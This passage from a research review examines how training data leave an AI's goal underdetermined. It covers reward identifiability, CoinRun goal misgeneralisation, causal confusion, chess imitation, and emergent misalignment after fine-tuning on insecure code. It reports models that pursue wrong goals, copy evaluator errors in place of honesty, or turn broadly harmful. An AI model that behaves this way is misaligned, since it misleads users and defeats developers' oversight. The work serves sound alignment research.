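No amount of data can separate two reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to work out what each common source of data leaves open. Their results for demonstrations depend on how the demonstrator chooses actions. An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action, while a Boltzmann-rational one usually takes good actions but sometimes worse ones, with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss in expected reward grows.

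| Demonstrator | What the analyst sees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The whole policy | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same |
| Boltzmann-rational | Samples of its behaviour | The same, and every reward in states it can't reach |
| Optimal | Samples of its behaviour | Any change that keeps its actions optimal in the states it visits |

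The first two rows also hold for a demonstrator that gets a bonus for randomness. The equivalence between SFT and inverse Q-learning assumes this kind of demonstrator. In all these cases, the analyst has to know how random the demonstrator is.

In plain text generation, each action has only one possible next state, so there is no averaging over next states. If the writer is Boltzmann-rational, the data therefore determine the reward function up to potential shaping on the prompts they cover. This strongly supports the claim that data fix a reward function. Skalse and colleagues also point out that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the purpose is to find the best policy in the same environment, since every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy.

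The claim fails for unreachable states. A reply only adds tokens to its prompt, so a writer who starts from one prompt never reaches another. If a prompt has no chance of appearing in the data, it and all its continuations are unreachable, and the reward there can take any value. Unlimited data in these theorems means unlimited draws from the same distribution, which never include the missing prompt. In the assistant's case, a reward for truth and a reward for agreement could be identical on all prompts where users are right and opposite on all the others.

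Data from an optimal demonstrator reveals less about the objective than data from one who makes mistakes. If the writer of the transcripts always corrects the user, the transcripts show only that correcting has a higher total reward than agreeing. If the writer corrects the user only 80% of the time, the frequency of the mistakes also shows how large the difference is.

When annotators compare two pieces of behaviour and always choose the better one, their choices reveal only how the behaviours rank. When they make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequency of the mistakes also reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring the size this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If annotators also make mistakes for other reasons, such as tiredness or a preference for long answers, the inferred sizes will be wrong even with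 unlimited data.

The theorems don't apply to text exactly as stated, because they assume a discount and runs that never end, while texts end and the usual models of text generation don't discount later tokens. The shaping argument still holds, because the terms also cancel without a discount as long as $\Phi$ is zero for finished texts. The point about unreachable prompts depends on neither assumption. The exact lists of what remains open would need new proofs for text.

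### When the same action has different results

A learned reward can also mislead in states that the data do cover. Suppose an agent with access to a computer runs a script that succeeds nine times out of ten during training, and the reward depends on the result. Consider two reward functions:

| | Success | Error | Average in training (90% success) | Average in use (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
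| Reward A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |

A and B give running the script the same average value in training, so an agent would behave the same way under either. If the script later fails half the time, A still favours running it, while B heavily penalises it. Rewards of 0 for success and 10 for an error would also average 1 in training, where the script fails one time in ten, but would average 5 in use. Because the two rewards can be set separately, they can be chosen to match the training average and produce any average in use.

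Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any set of target values for actions in the new environment, some reward function fits the training environment exactly as well as the true reward and gives those values wherever the probabilities of an action's results have changed. If these probabilities have changed for enough states and actions, a reward learned in training comes with no guarantee in the new environment.

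The theorem applies only if the transition probabilities change between training and use and the reward depends on the next state. Adding a token to a text has the same effect in both settings, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that only writes a single reply. It becomes relevant when the model uses tools, since files and websites change, and in long conversations, where the next state includes the user's replies. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action removes the problem, but that assumption is hard to defend for an agent whose task is to bring about an outcome.

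### Goals and competence

All these results depend on the assumption that the demonstrator is at least roughly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$, and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

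For any planner there is a reversed planner, $-p$, which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Giving it the reversed reward restores the original behaviour:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

An assistant that always tells the truth could be a competent agent that values truth. It could equally be an agent that values falsehood and always picks the reply that is worst by its own values. Both agents would give the same reply to every possible prompt, so no observation of the policy can separate $R$ from $-R$. Truth and agreement are easier to separate, because an agent that values truth and one that values agreement would reply differently to a single user with a false belief.

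The second description is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simpler descriptions gives little reason to reject the second.

Choosing the simplest explanation can lead to even less helpful ones. One is a planner that ignores its reward and always carries out the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what the agent does and 0 for anything else. Every explanation has to generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself, and these two add only a few lines to it.

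Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about reversed and empty explanations for any programming language that can express the operations briefly. They only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex, and they support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person's planner would have to include such facts.

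Either description is enough to predict what the same assistant will write, since both predict the same replies. The difference becomes serious when someone extracts a reward and has a more capable system maximise it, because a system that maximised $-R$ competently would produce falsehoods. The argument therefore weakens the claim that data determine a reward function much more than it weakens the claim that they determine what a model does on new prompts.

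### Replies to the planner problem

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. People must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. One example is the assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which fixes the planner in advance and so excludes the reversed planner.

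Developers have some grounds for assuming that a trained model pursues its objective competently. They know that training raised the model's score, and a process that rewards success is unlikely to produce an agent that reliably acts against its own objective. But this evidence comes from the training process, which is consistent with the argument that evidence beyond the model's behaviour is needed.

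An assumption about the planner can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human choice will be free of error, and that the important question is whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward. They cite experiments in which inaccurate models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

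Collecting behaviour from several environments helps with a different part of the problem. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely set the results of every action needs only a small number of environments, growing logarithmically with the problem's size, to recover an optimal agent's reward up to changes of unit. The assistant's developers could do something similar by adding users who are wrong and users who offer no answer. This doesn't help rule out the reversed planner, because $(-p,-R)$ matches $(p,R)$ in the new environments too.

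The right experiment can identify some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies AI systems that learn about a user whose experience passes through a biased filter. When the bias is static, a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment produce the same distribution of actions, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. When the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does, a block of trials with zero reward makes it identifiable. Whether intervening helps therefore depends on the form of the bias, which one would have to know or assume beforehand.

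Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward that fits the data instead of trying to find the one true reward, and choose the policy whose worst loss across those rewards is smallest. Suppose that correcting a mistaken user earns 1 under the reward for truth and 0 under the reward for agreement, and that agreeing with the user earns 0 and 1 respectively. Their method would then correct the user half the time, for a worst-case loss of 0.5. This policy reflects how little the transcripts reveal about such users, but it would make for a poor assistant. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no good robust solution and recommend collecting more feedback for those.

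### Equal loss and different behaviour

One can reach a similar conclusion about language models without mentioning rewards. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models can behave in markedly different ways even when the divergence between their distributions is zero or nearly zero and their test loss is therefore practically the same. In their three examples, the models differ in how they extend a rule to new cases without examples, how they learn from examples in their prompts, and how well they respond to fine-tuning.

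This can happen because the divergence weights each context by its frequency. Suppose a mistaken user appears in one conversation out of a million, and the replies in the data correct that user 99% of the time. A model that corrects the user only 1% of the time has a divergence of about 4.5 in that context. Averaged over all conversations, this adds 0.0000045 to the loss, far too little to notice next to the ordinary variation between training runs.

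Two networks with different weights can give the same probabilities on every prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the two models may no longer match after further training.

Reizinger and colleagues conclude that explaining the useful abilities of language models requires a theory of inductive bias, and that low loss on fresh text is not enough. The same reasoning applies to the models' goals, but it doesn't show that models with equal loss usually differ in important ways. Developers train many models on similar text, and those models could generalise alike if they share an architecture and an optimiser.

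### How many examples would settle it

The results so far distinguish between data that can separate two objectives and data that can't. Bayesian reasoning shows how much difference this makes. Start with a learner that considers two hypotheses about the writer of the assistant's transcripts, that the writer is pursuing truth or that the writer is pursuing agreement. Under either hypothesis, the writer makes mistakes 5% of the time. After each example, the learner multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio:

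$$\frac{P(\text{truth}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{agreement})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(\text{reply}_i\mid\text{truth})}{P(\text{reply}_i\mid\text{agreement})}$$

The ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, when the reply corrects a user's mistake, and 0.95/0.95, or 1, when it confirms something the user has right. Suppose the learner begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 against truth, the intended goal.

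| Examples added | Odds of truth to agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 in which the user is right | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 correction of a mistaken user | 19 to 1,000 |
| 2 corrections | 361 to 1,000 |
| 3 corrections | 6,859 to 1,000, or about 7 to 1 |
| 4 corrections | about 130 to 1 |

Three examples that favor the intended goal over the alternative are enough to overcome a strong initial leaning, and five would be enough if the initial odds against the intended goal were a million to one. A million examples that fit both goals equally well would not change those odds. On this picture, developers should worry much less about the strength of a model's inductive bias than about whether their data contain any examples that separate the goals they care about.

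That conclusion depends on which hypotheses are compared. If all three corrections concern capital cities, they support the rule "correct mistakes about geography and agree about everything else" as strongly as they support the goal of truth. Only a correction on another subject would change the odds between the two. Designing examples that separate rival goals therefore requires some idea of what those goals are. The examples must also be independent. Three copies of one conversation, or three replies by one writer with an unusual habit, shift the odds by less than a factor of 19³.

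### Why a trained network can differ from the ideal learner

A neural network doesn't keep a list of goals and multiply their odds. Training changes its weights by small steps that lower the average loss, and an informative example gets no special treatment. A very small reward model illustrates the effect. Let it score a reply by

$$r=w_t\cdot\text{truth}+w_a\cdot\text{agreement}$$

where each feature is 1 if the reply has it and 0 if not, and both weights start at zero. In most training pairs, the preferred reply is true and agrees with the user, and the other is neither. The loss on these pairs depends only on the sum $w_t+w_a$, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount. The model comes to value truth and agreement equally, which is neither of the two goals that the Bayesian learner considered.

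If we now add one pair in which the preferred reply corrects a mistaken user, a single step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises $w_t$ by 0.005 and lowers $w_a$ by 0.005. The model then prefers the correction with a probability of about 50.25%, and after three such pairs about 50.75%. The Bayesian learner, starting from even odds, would favour truth by 19 to 1 after the first pair. Repeating the three pairs many times would eventually make the small model prefer corrections strongly, so the information is in the data. How much of it the model learns depends on the learning rate, the number of repetitions and how long training lasts.

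The theorems and experiments in *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* suggest that preference training, whether by the log-ratio method or with a separate reward model, makes models value every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. According to the post, this happens even with unlimited data and no wrongly labelled preferences. If this holds for large models, an assistant trained on transcripts where truth and agreement correlate will value both to some extent.

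The post proposes adding pairs of equally good replies with random labels. In the small model above, a pair could be two equally true replies, only one of which agrees with the user. If people prefer each half the time, the loss on these pairs is lowest when $w_a=0$, so the model gives agreement no weight of its own. The researchers report better behaviour outside the training distribution in tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model. As with the Bayesian learner's corrections, someone has to think of the unwanted feature before writing pairs that cancel it out.

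### Training environments that can't separate two goals

Friedl and colleagues turn these ideas into a formal model of training. They represent the environment as a causal diagram, which shows how facts about the world influence one another, what the system can observe and what determines its score. They use "goal-environment ambiguity" to mean that two goals make the same policies optimal throughout training. Another goal diverges substantially from the training goal if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for that other goal does very badly on the training goal.

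They then prove that training may produce a system that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere if two conditions hold. The first is that the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one. The second is that the training method may produce any system that performs optimally in training, which means that it has no helpful inductive bias to favor some of these systems over others. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and is valuable because it makes these conditions explicit.

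This matters most for questions whose answers the developers can't check. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. No instrument records sunshine, so the developers can only score answers about it against their own best guess. A model that says what it believes and a model that predicts the developers' guess get the same score as long as the guesses are right.

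Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes a model can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally on all distributions will copy the evaluator's judgments, mistakes included. In Bayesian terms, each mistake is a separating example that favours the wrong goal, so careless labels can do more harm than missing ones. At the 5% error rate used above, three learnable mistakes would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of honesty into about 7 to 1 against it.

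If the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training method that favors neither honest nor dishonest models may produce either. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one. Real training methods are not neutral in this way, so the theorem doesn't predict what they will produce. But it shows that anyone who expects perfect feedback alone to produce honesty is relying on an inductive bias, and should be able to explain which one. Developers could also use evidence from inside the model, since the theorem covers only training that depends on the system's behavior.

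*Alignment via Generalization* addresses the same gap by analyzing how many different requirements a learner must see before it also meets the rest. In the assistant's case, "confirm correct answers" and "correct wrong ones" would be separate requirements, and a million examples of the first would still count as one requirement. The paper's guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the requirements a learner has seen with those it hasn't.

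### When the agent keeps adapting

In the models above, the system finishes training before it meets new situations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) instead studies agents that keep adapting. It uses an evolutionary model in which the environment copies and selects agents according to their actions. In the basic version, the fastest-growing family of agents takes each action as often as the environment rewards it.

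A simple case shows why this can happen. Suppose that in each generation the environment rewards either correcting users (80% of the time) or agreeing with them (20%), and that only the agents that took the rewarded action leave copies. A family in which a share $q$ of the agents correct users then grows at a long-run rate that depends on

$$0.8\log q+0.2\log(1-q)$$

This expression is highest at $q=0.8$. A family that always corrected users would die out the first time the environment rewarded agreement. The negative of the expression is the average loss of a language model trained on data with 80% corrections, so this kind of selection and next-token training favour the same mixture. Neither the growing family nor the language model has to contain an agent that wants to correct people.

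The paper also considers agents with several objectives that can conflict. If an agent adds up its objectives with fixed weights, it will break a rule for a valuable enough task, however much weight the rule has. If the rule has a weight of 100, for example, a task worth 101 is enough. Training data in which no task was worth more than 50 would show perfect obedience, and the rule's weight would remain unknown.

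An agent can instead learn from experience how to trade off its objectives, which avoids the fixed threshold. But what it has learned can change when it later receives different rewards, and violations can occur long before its general disposition changes. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, the results also depended on the training target and on how much past experience the network retained. The data that developers chose determine such an agent's behaviour only until it starts being rewarded for something else.

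## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Researchers use games to study which goal training produces when several fit the data. A game's designer decides what earns reward, so the intended goal is known. The designer can also identify other goals that fit the training levels and build new levels in which the goals lead to different behavior. Nobody can do this as thoroughly for an assistant that talks to millions of people.

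### The coin experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else is rewarded. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. On every level, therefore, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

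Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this competent pursuit of the wrong goal "goal misgeneralisation".

An agent that ignores coins can look partly successful because it still runs into many of them by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues, who also repeated the experiment, found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

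Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly on some of the levels. Doing this on 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and an ideal Bayesian learner would need only a handful of such levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent seek coins wherever they were. A similar change worked less well in a maze game, where a mouse had learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. The cheese's position had to vary over quite a large region before the mouse stopped relying on the location.

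Either of two goals could explain the agent's behaviour, going right or going to the wall at the end of the level. To tell them apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The network's other output, called the critic, estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the two parts of the network, trained on the same levels with different losses, had learned different substitutes for the coin.

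### What decides between goals that fit

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so this choice of architecture doesn't by itself determine which feature an agent follows either. The particular shapes, colours and training details must also matter.

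In the later study, researchers trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to reach a second. They placed each agent in mazes with various pairs of objects. They used the agent's choices in some pairs to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the other pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although the training reward did not require the agents to choose so consistently. This is good evidence that the agents had effective objectives, at least in these mazes, because the researchers had not used the predicted choices to fit the scores.

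Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two goal objects shared a colour or shape, the agent learned to value the shared feature more and the new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the final preferences significantly, even though the agent trained on the same two tasks. Predicting the objective therefore requires knowing the order of the training data as well as its content. The researchers could predict much of the agent's behaviour from the full training history, using a model with only a few parameters.

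Agents can also adopt the wrong goal even when the training data contain evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, apples give a reward, monsters take reward away, and shields protect against monsters but give no reward. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and collecting shields made sense. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then still favored shields over apples. It had received rewards for apples and never for shields, but it had seen too few situations without monsters for the difference to matter much. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

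### A language model that asks too many questions

Shah and colleagues also reported a case in 2022 that involved a language model and no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, with ten example dialogues. In each one, a computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns, then evaluated an expression containing them, such as *x* + *y* − 3.

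Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked needless questions when an expression had no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied. The ten examples fit the intended goal of finding the value with as few questions as possible, but also the goal of asking at least one question first. The instructions at the top of the prompt favoured the intended goal, since they mentioned expressions with zero unknowns and told the computer to give the value once all the variables were known.

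The examples were in the prompt and didn't change Gopher's weights, so this is evidence about how a trained model interprets examples, not about how training data shape a model. Gopher may also have only been continuing a format in which a question always came first. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to produce goal misgeneralisation, and that such cases provide little evidence of how common it is.

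### Choosing training levels by regret

Adding random coins is easy for someone who already suspects that the agent is ignoring coins. More recently, researchers have tried to identify the useful levels without knowing the rival goal. The 2023 replication of the coin experiment tested an agent that kept learning on the new levels without any reward. This agent went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

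Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) take a more general approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They first explain why ordinary training can fail even when the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior in some levels. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and lies in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. In their first theorem, they prove more generally that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can count as a success if the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than the training method's margin of error.

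Their alternative uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns there. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\theta$, with $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected reward,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on any level where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such levels are. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, and so on any mixture of levels it meets later.

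In practice, a second process called the adversary keeps selecting levels on which the agent's regret appears high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on three maze tasks, varying the share of separating levels from 10% down to 0.001% and also testing zero. Ordinary training needed about 10% to succeed in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. The strongest version did well in all three tasks at every share above zero. It used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is feasible for a small maze but rarely in other environments.

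The more realistic versions estimated the best possible reward on a level from the highest reward the agent had earned there. This failed in a task where the agent collects keys to open chests and only the chests give reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward on the separating levels by luck. The adversary's regret estimates for those levels were therefore too low, and it underused them. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

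The methods also failed when separating levels were absent or too rare for the adversary to find. One method could edit levels, but in the main experiments its edits could not create separating levels. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the method sometimes succeeded even when the starting supply contained no separating levels.

Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is correct on the separating levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, because the program stores the cheese's location, but an assistant's developers can't always tell which reply is true.

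### Causal confusion

All the agents in the maze and coin experiments learned from rewards. A related problem occurs when a model only copies demonstrations, as in SFT. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. One version of the model sees only the road. The other also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. This second version may learn to brake when the light is on, and so drive worse even though it has more information.

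A model can predict the driver's braking accurately by copying the light, which shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. Suppose that in every 400 frames of video, the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row. A model that copies the light is wrong in only two of those frames, when the driver starts and stops braking, so it is right 99.5% of the time. But if the model drives a car that starts with the brake off, the car never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

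New recordings of the same driver would not reveal the fault, because the brake light predicts braking equally well in them. The correlation fails only once the model's own actions control the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, because it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

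De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the car example in two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with or without a display of the demonstrator's previous action. The networks given this display needed many more demonstrations to match the others' performance, or never matched it. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's moves on new data better than the other networks but earned less reward when they played.

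De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues with simulated driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One model had access to the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on fresh demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
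| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with the lower prediction error drove a shorter distance and had about twice as many collisions. This is strong evidence against using loss on new demonstrations to judge whether a model has learned what the demonstrator was doing.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy requires information that the recordings lack. They train one network that can use or ignore each part of its input, then try different combinations in the environment and keep those that earn the most reward. This took only tens of episodes in the control tasks. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games.

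Causal confusion is weaker evidence about goals than the coin experiment. The coin agent crosses the level competently but goes to the wrong place, whereas a car that copies its brake light drives badly, and it would be odd to say that its goal is to brake when the light is on. The causal confusion experiments do show that demonstrations can leave a model's behaviour undetermined once it acts on its own.

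### Chess models that outplay their sources

Imitation can also produce a model that performs better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million weights to predict the text of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. The training text included the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings.

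At a sampling temperature of 0.001, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next character, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it was trained on. These results do not by themselves show that the first two models had inferred that the players wanted to win and had adopted that goal.

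Zhang and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Suppose that $k$ players contribute equally to the data in every position. A model that matches the data perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, plays each move as often as the players do on average. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs:

$$R(\text{model})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\text{player}_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

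At temperature 1, a model that imitates a group of players can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players. If they find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time, the best move is the most common, and a model at a temperature near zero always plays it. But if the players all make the same mistake 60% of the time, the model always makes that mistake.

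Zhang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to assess moves by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. These uneven gains are consistent with the vote mainly removing occasional blunders.

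The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher rating limits. This may be why the third model failed to improve on its sources, but three data sets are not much evidence, and the researchers could measure variety only in those common positions.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the condition more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on invented facts from simulated experts. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the experts' accuracy. Voting fails when people share a misconception, so the data must then contain more text from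 those who know the subject.

None of this requires a model that tries to win. If the players in the data had all been trying to lose, but made different mistakes in doing so, the same procedure should produce a model that loses more reliably than they do. The chess models do seem to track who is winning, since their internal representations of positions cluster by the chance of victory. But a model that only predicts moves also needs this information, because players play differently when they are losing. A better test would use positions where most weak players choose the same losing move. A model that imitates should choose that move too, while one that tries to win should at least sometimes avoid it.

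### What carries over to large language models

The percentages in these experiments almost certainly don't carry over to other settings. Even among three similar mazes, the share of separating levels that ordinary training needed varied by a factor of ten. Most of the agents were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, and many learned from rewards. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before fine-tuning. This earlier training could help it learn the intended goal, or it could introduce rival goals that are absent from the fine-tuning data.

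The argument about rare examples applies better to language models, because next-token loss also gives rare examples little weight. The chess models are also similar to language models, since they are transformers trained with the same loss. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved reading comprehension in language models with up to 7 billion weights.

Causal confusion could plausibly occur in language models too. During SFT, a model predicts each token from earlier tokens that someone else wrote, but when it answers a user, it continues its own text. If replies that begin with "Yes" nearly always go on to agree, the model may learn to follow its own first word instead of checking the user's claim. The driving and Atari experiments make this worth testing, but they don't show that it happens in language models.

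*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model in simple grid worlds and gave it a goal in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, but in other worlds it was also drawn to useless keys. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on chests and keys likewise collected more keys than they needed, because collecting keys had usually led to reward in training. The language model had no such training in these grid worlds. The 2026 paper suggests that it learned to associate keys with progress from text about games in its training data. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require a model trained on text that describes keys differently.

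## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sometimes takes fewer than a hundred examples. Researchers can therefore start from the same model each time, change only the examples, and then ask the model about subjects the examples don't mention. Examples on one subject usually fit both a rule about that subject and a much broader one, so the model's answers on other subjects are evidence of which rule it learned.

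### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests, each paired with a reply containing insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the replies didn't warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned in this way also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

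The data contain only programming requests, so they fit the objectives "write insecure code" and "harm the user" equally well. A model that had learned only to write insecure code would have answered non-programming questions as it did before fine-tuning.

Betley, Tan and colleagues found the effect in several other models, though it was clearest in GPT-4o. They also tested base models, which have had pretraining but no training as an assistant. The share of misaligned answers depended heavily on how the transcript labelled the speaker whose turns the model wrote:

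| Label for the model's turns | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistant" | 2.6% | 58.2% |
| "User_2" | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The same code led to about ten times as many misaligned answers under the "Assistant" label. This may be because flawed code from an anonymous user is common on the internet and suggests only carelessness, while an assistant that delivers it without mentioning the flaws looks malicious.

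Another control set, in which users asked for the same kind of insecure code for educational purposes, supports this explanation. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. What a model learns therefore depends on the prompts as well as the replies, because a harmless reason in the prompt changes what the same reply suggests about the assistant. The researchers also compared these models with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that emergent misalignment is different from losing the tendency to refuse.

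They also concluded that a data set must implicitly contain malicious intent to produce the effect. Later evidence makes this doubtful as a general rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, once with the most upvoted answers and once with the most downvoted. Both sets led to broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. The people who wrote the upvoted answers presumably had no malicious intent. Some of the misalignment may instead come from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, including its safety training.

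### Bird names and economics questions

Fine-tuning can also change a model broadly without making it harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for the name of a bird species and the reply gave a 19th-century name that is now outdated. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century. It said the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

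The effect can also be political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and passed content moderation. Keyword filters and a manual review kept other subjects out. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and tested it on about 500 prompts, and another language model scored the political lean of the replies.

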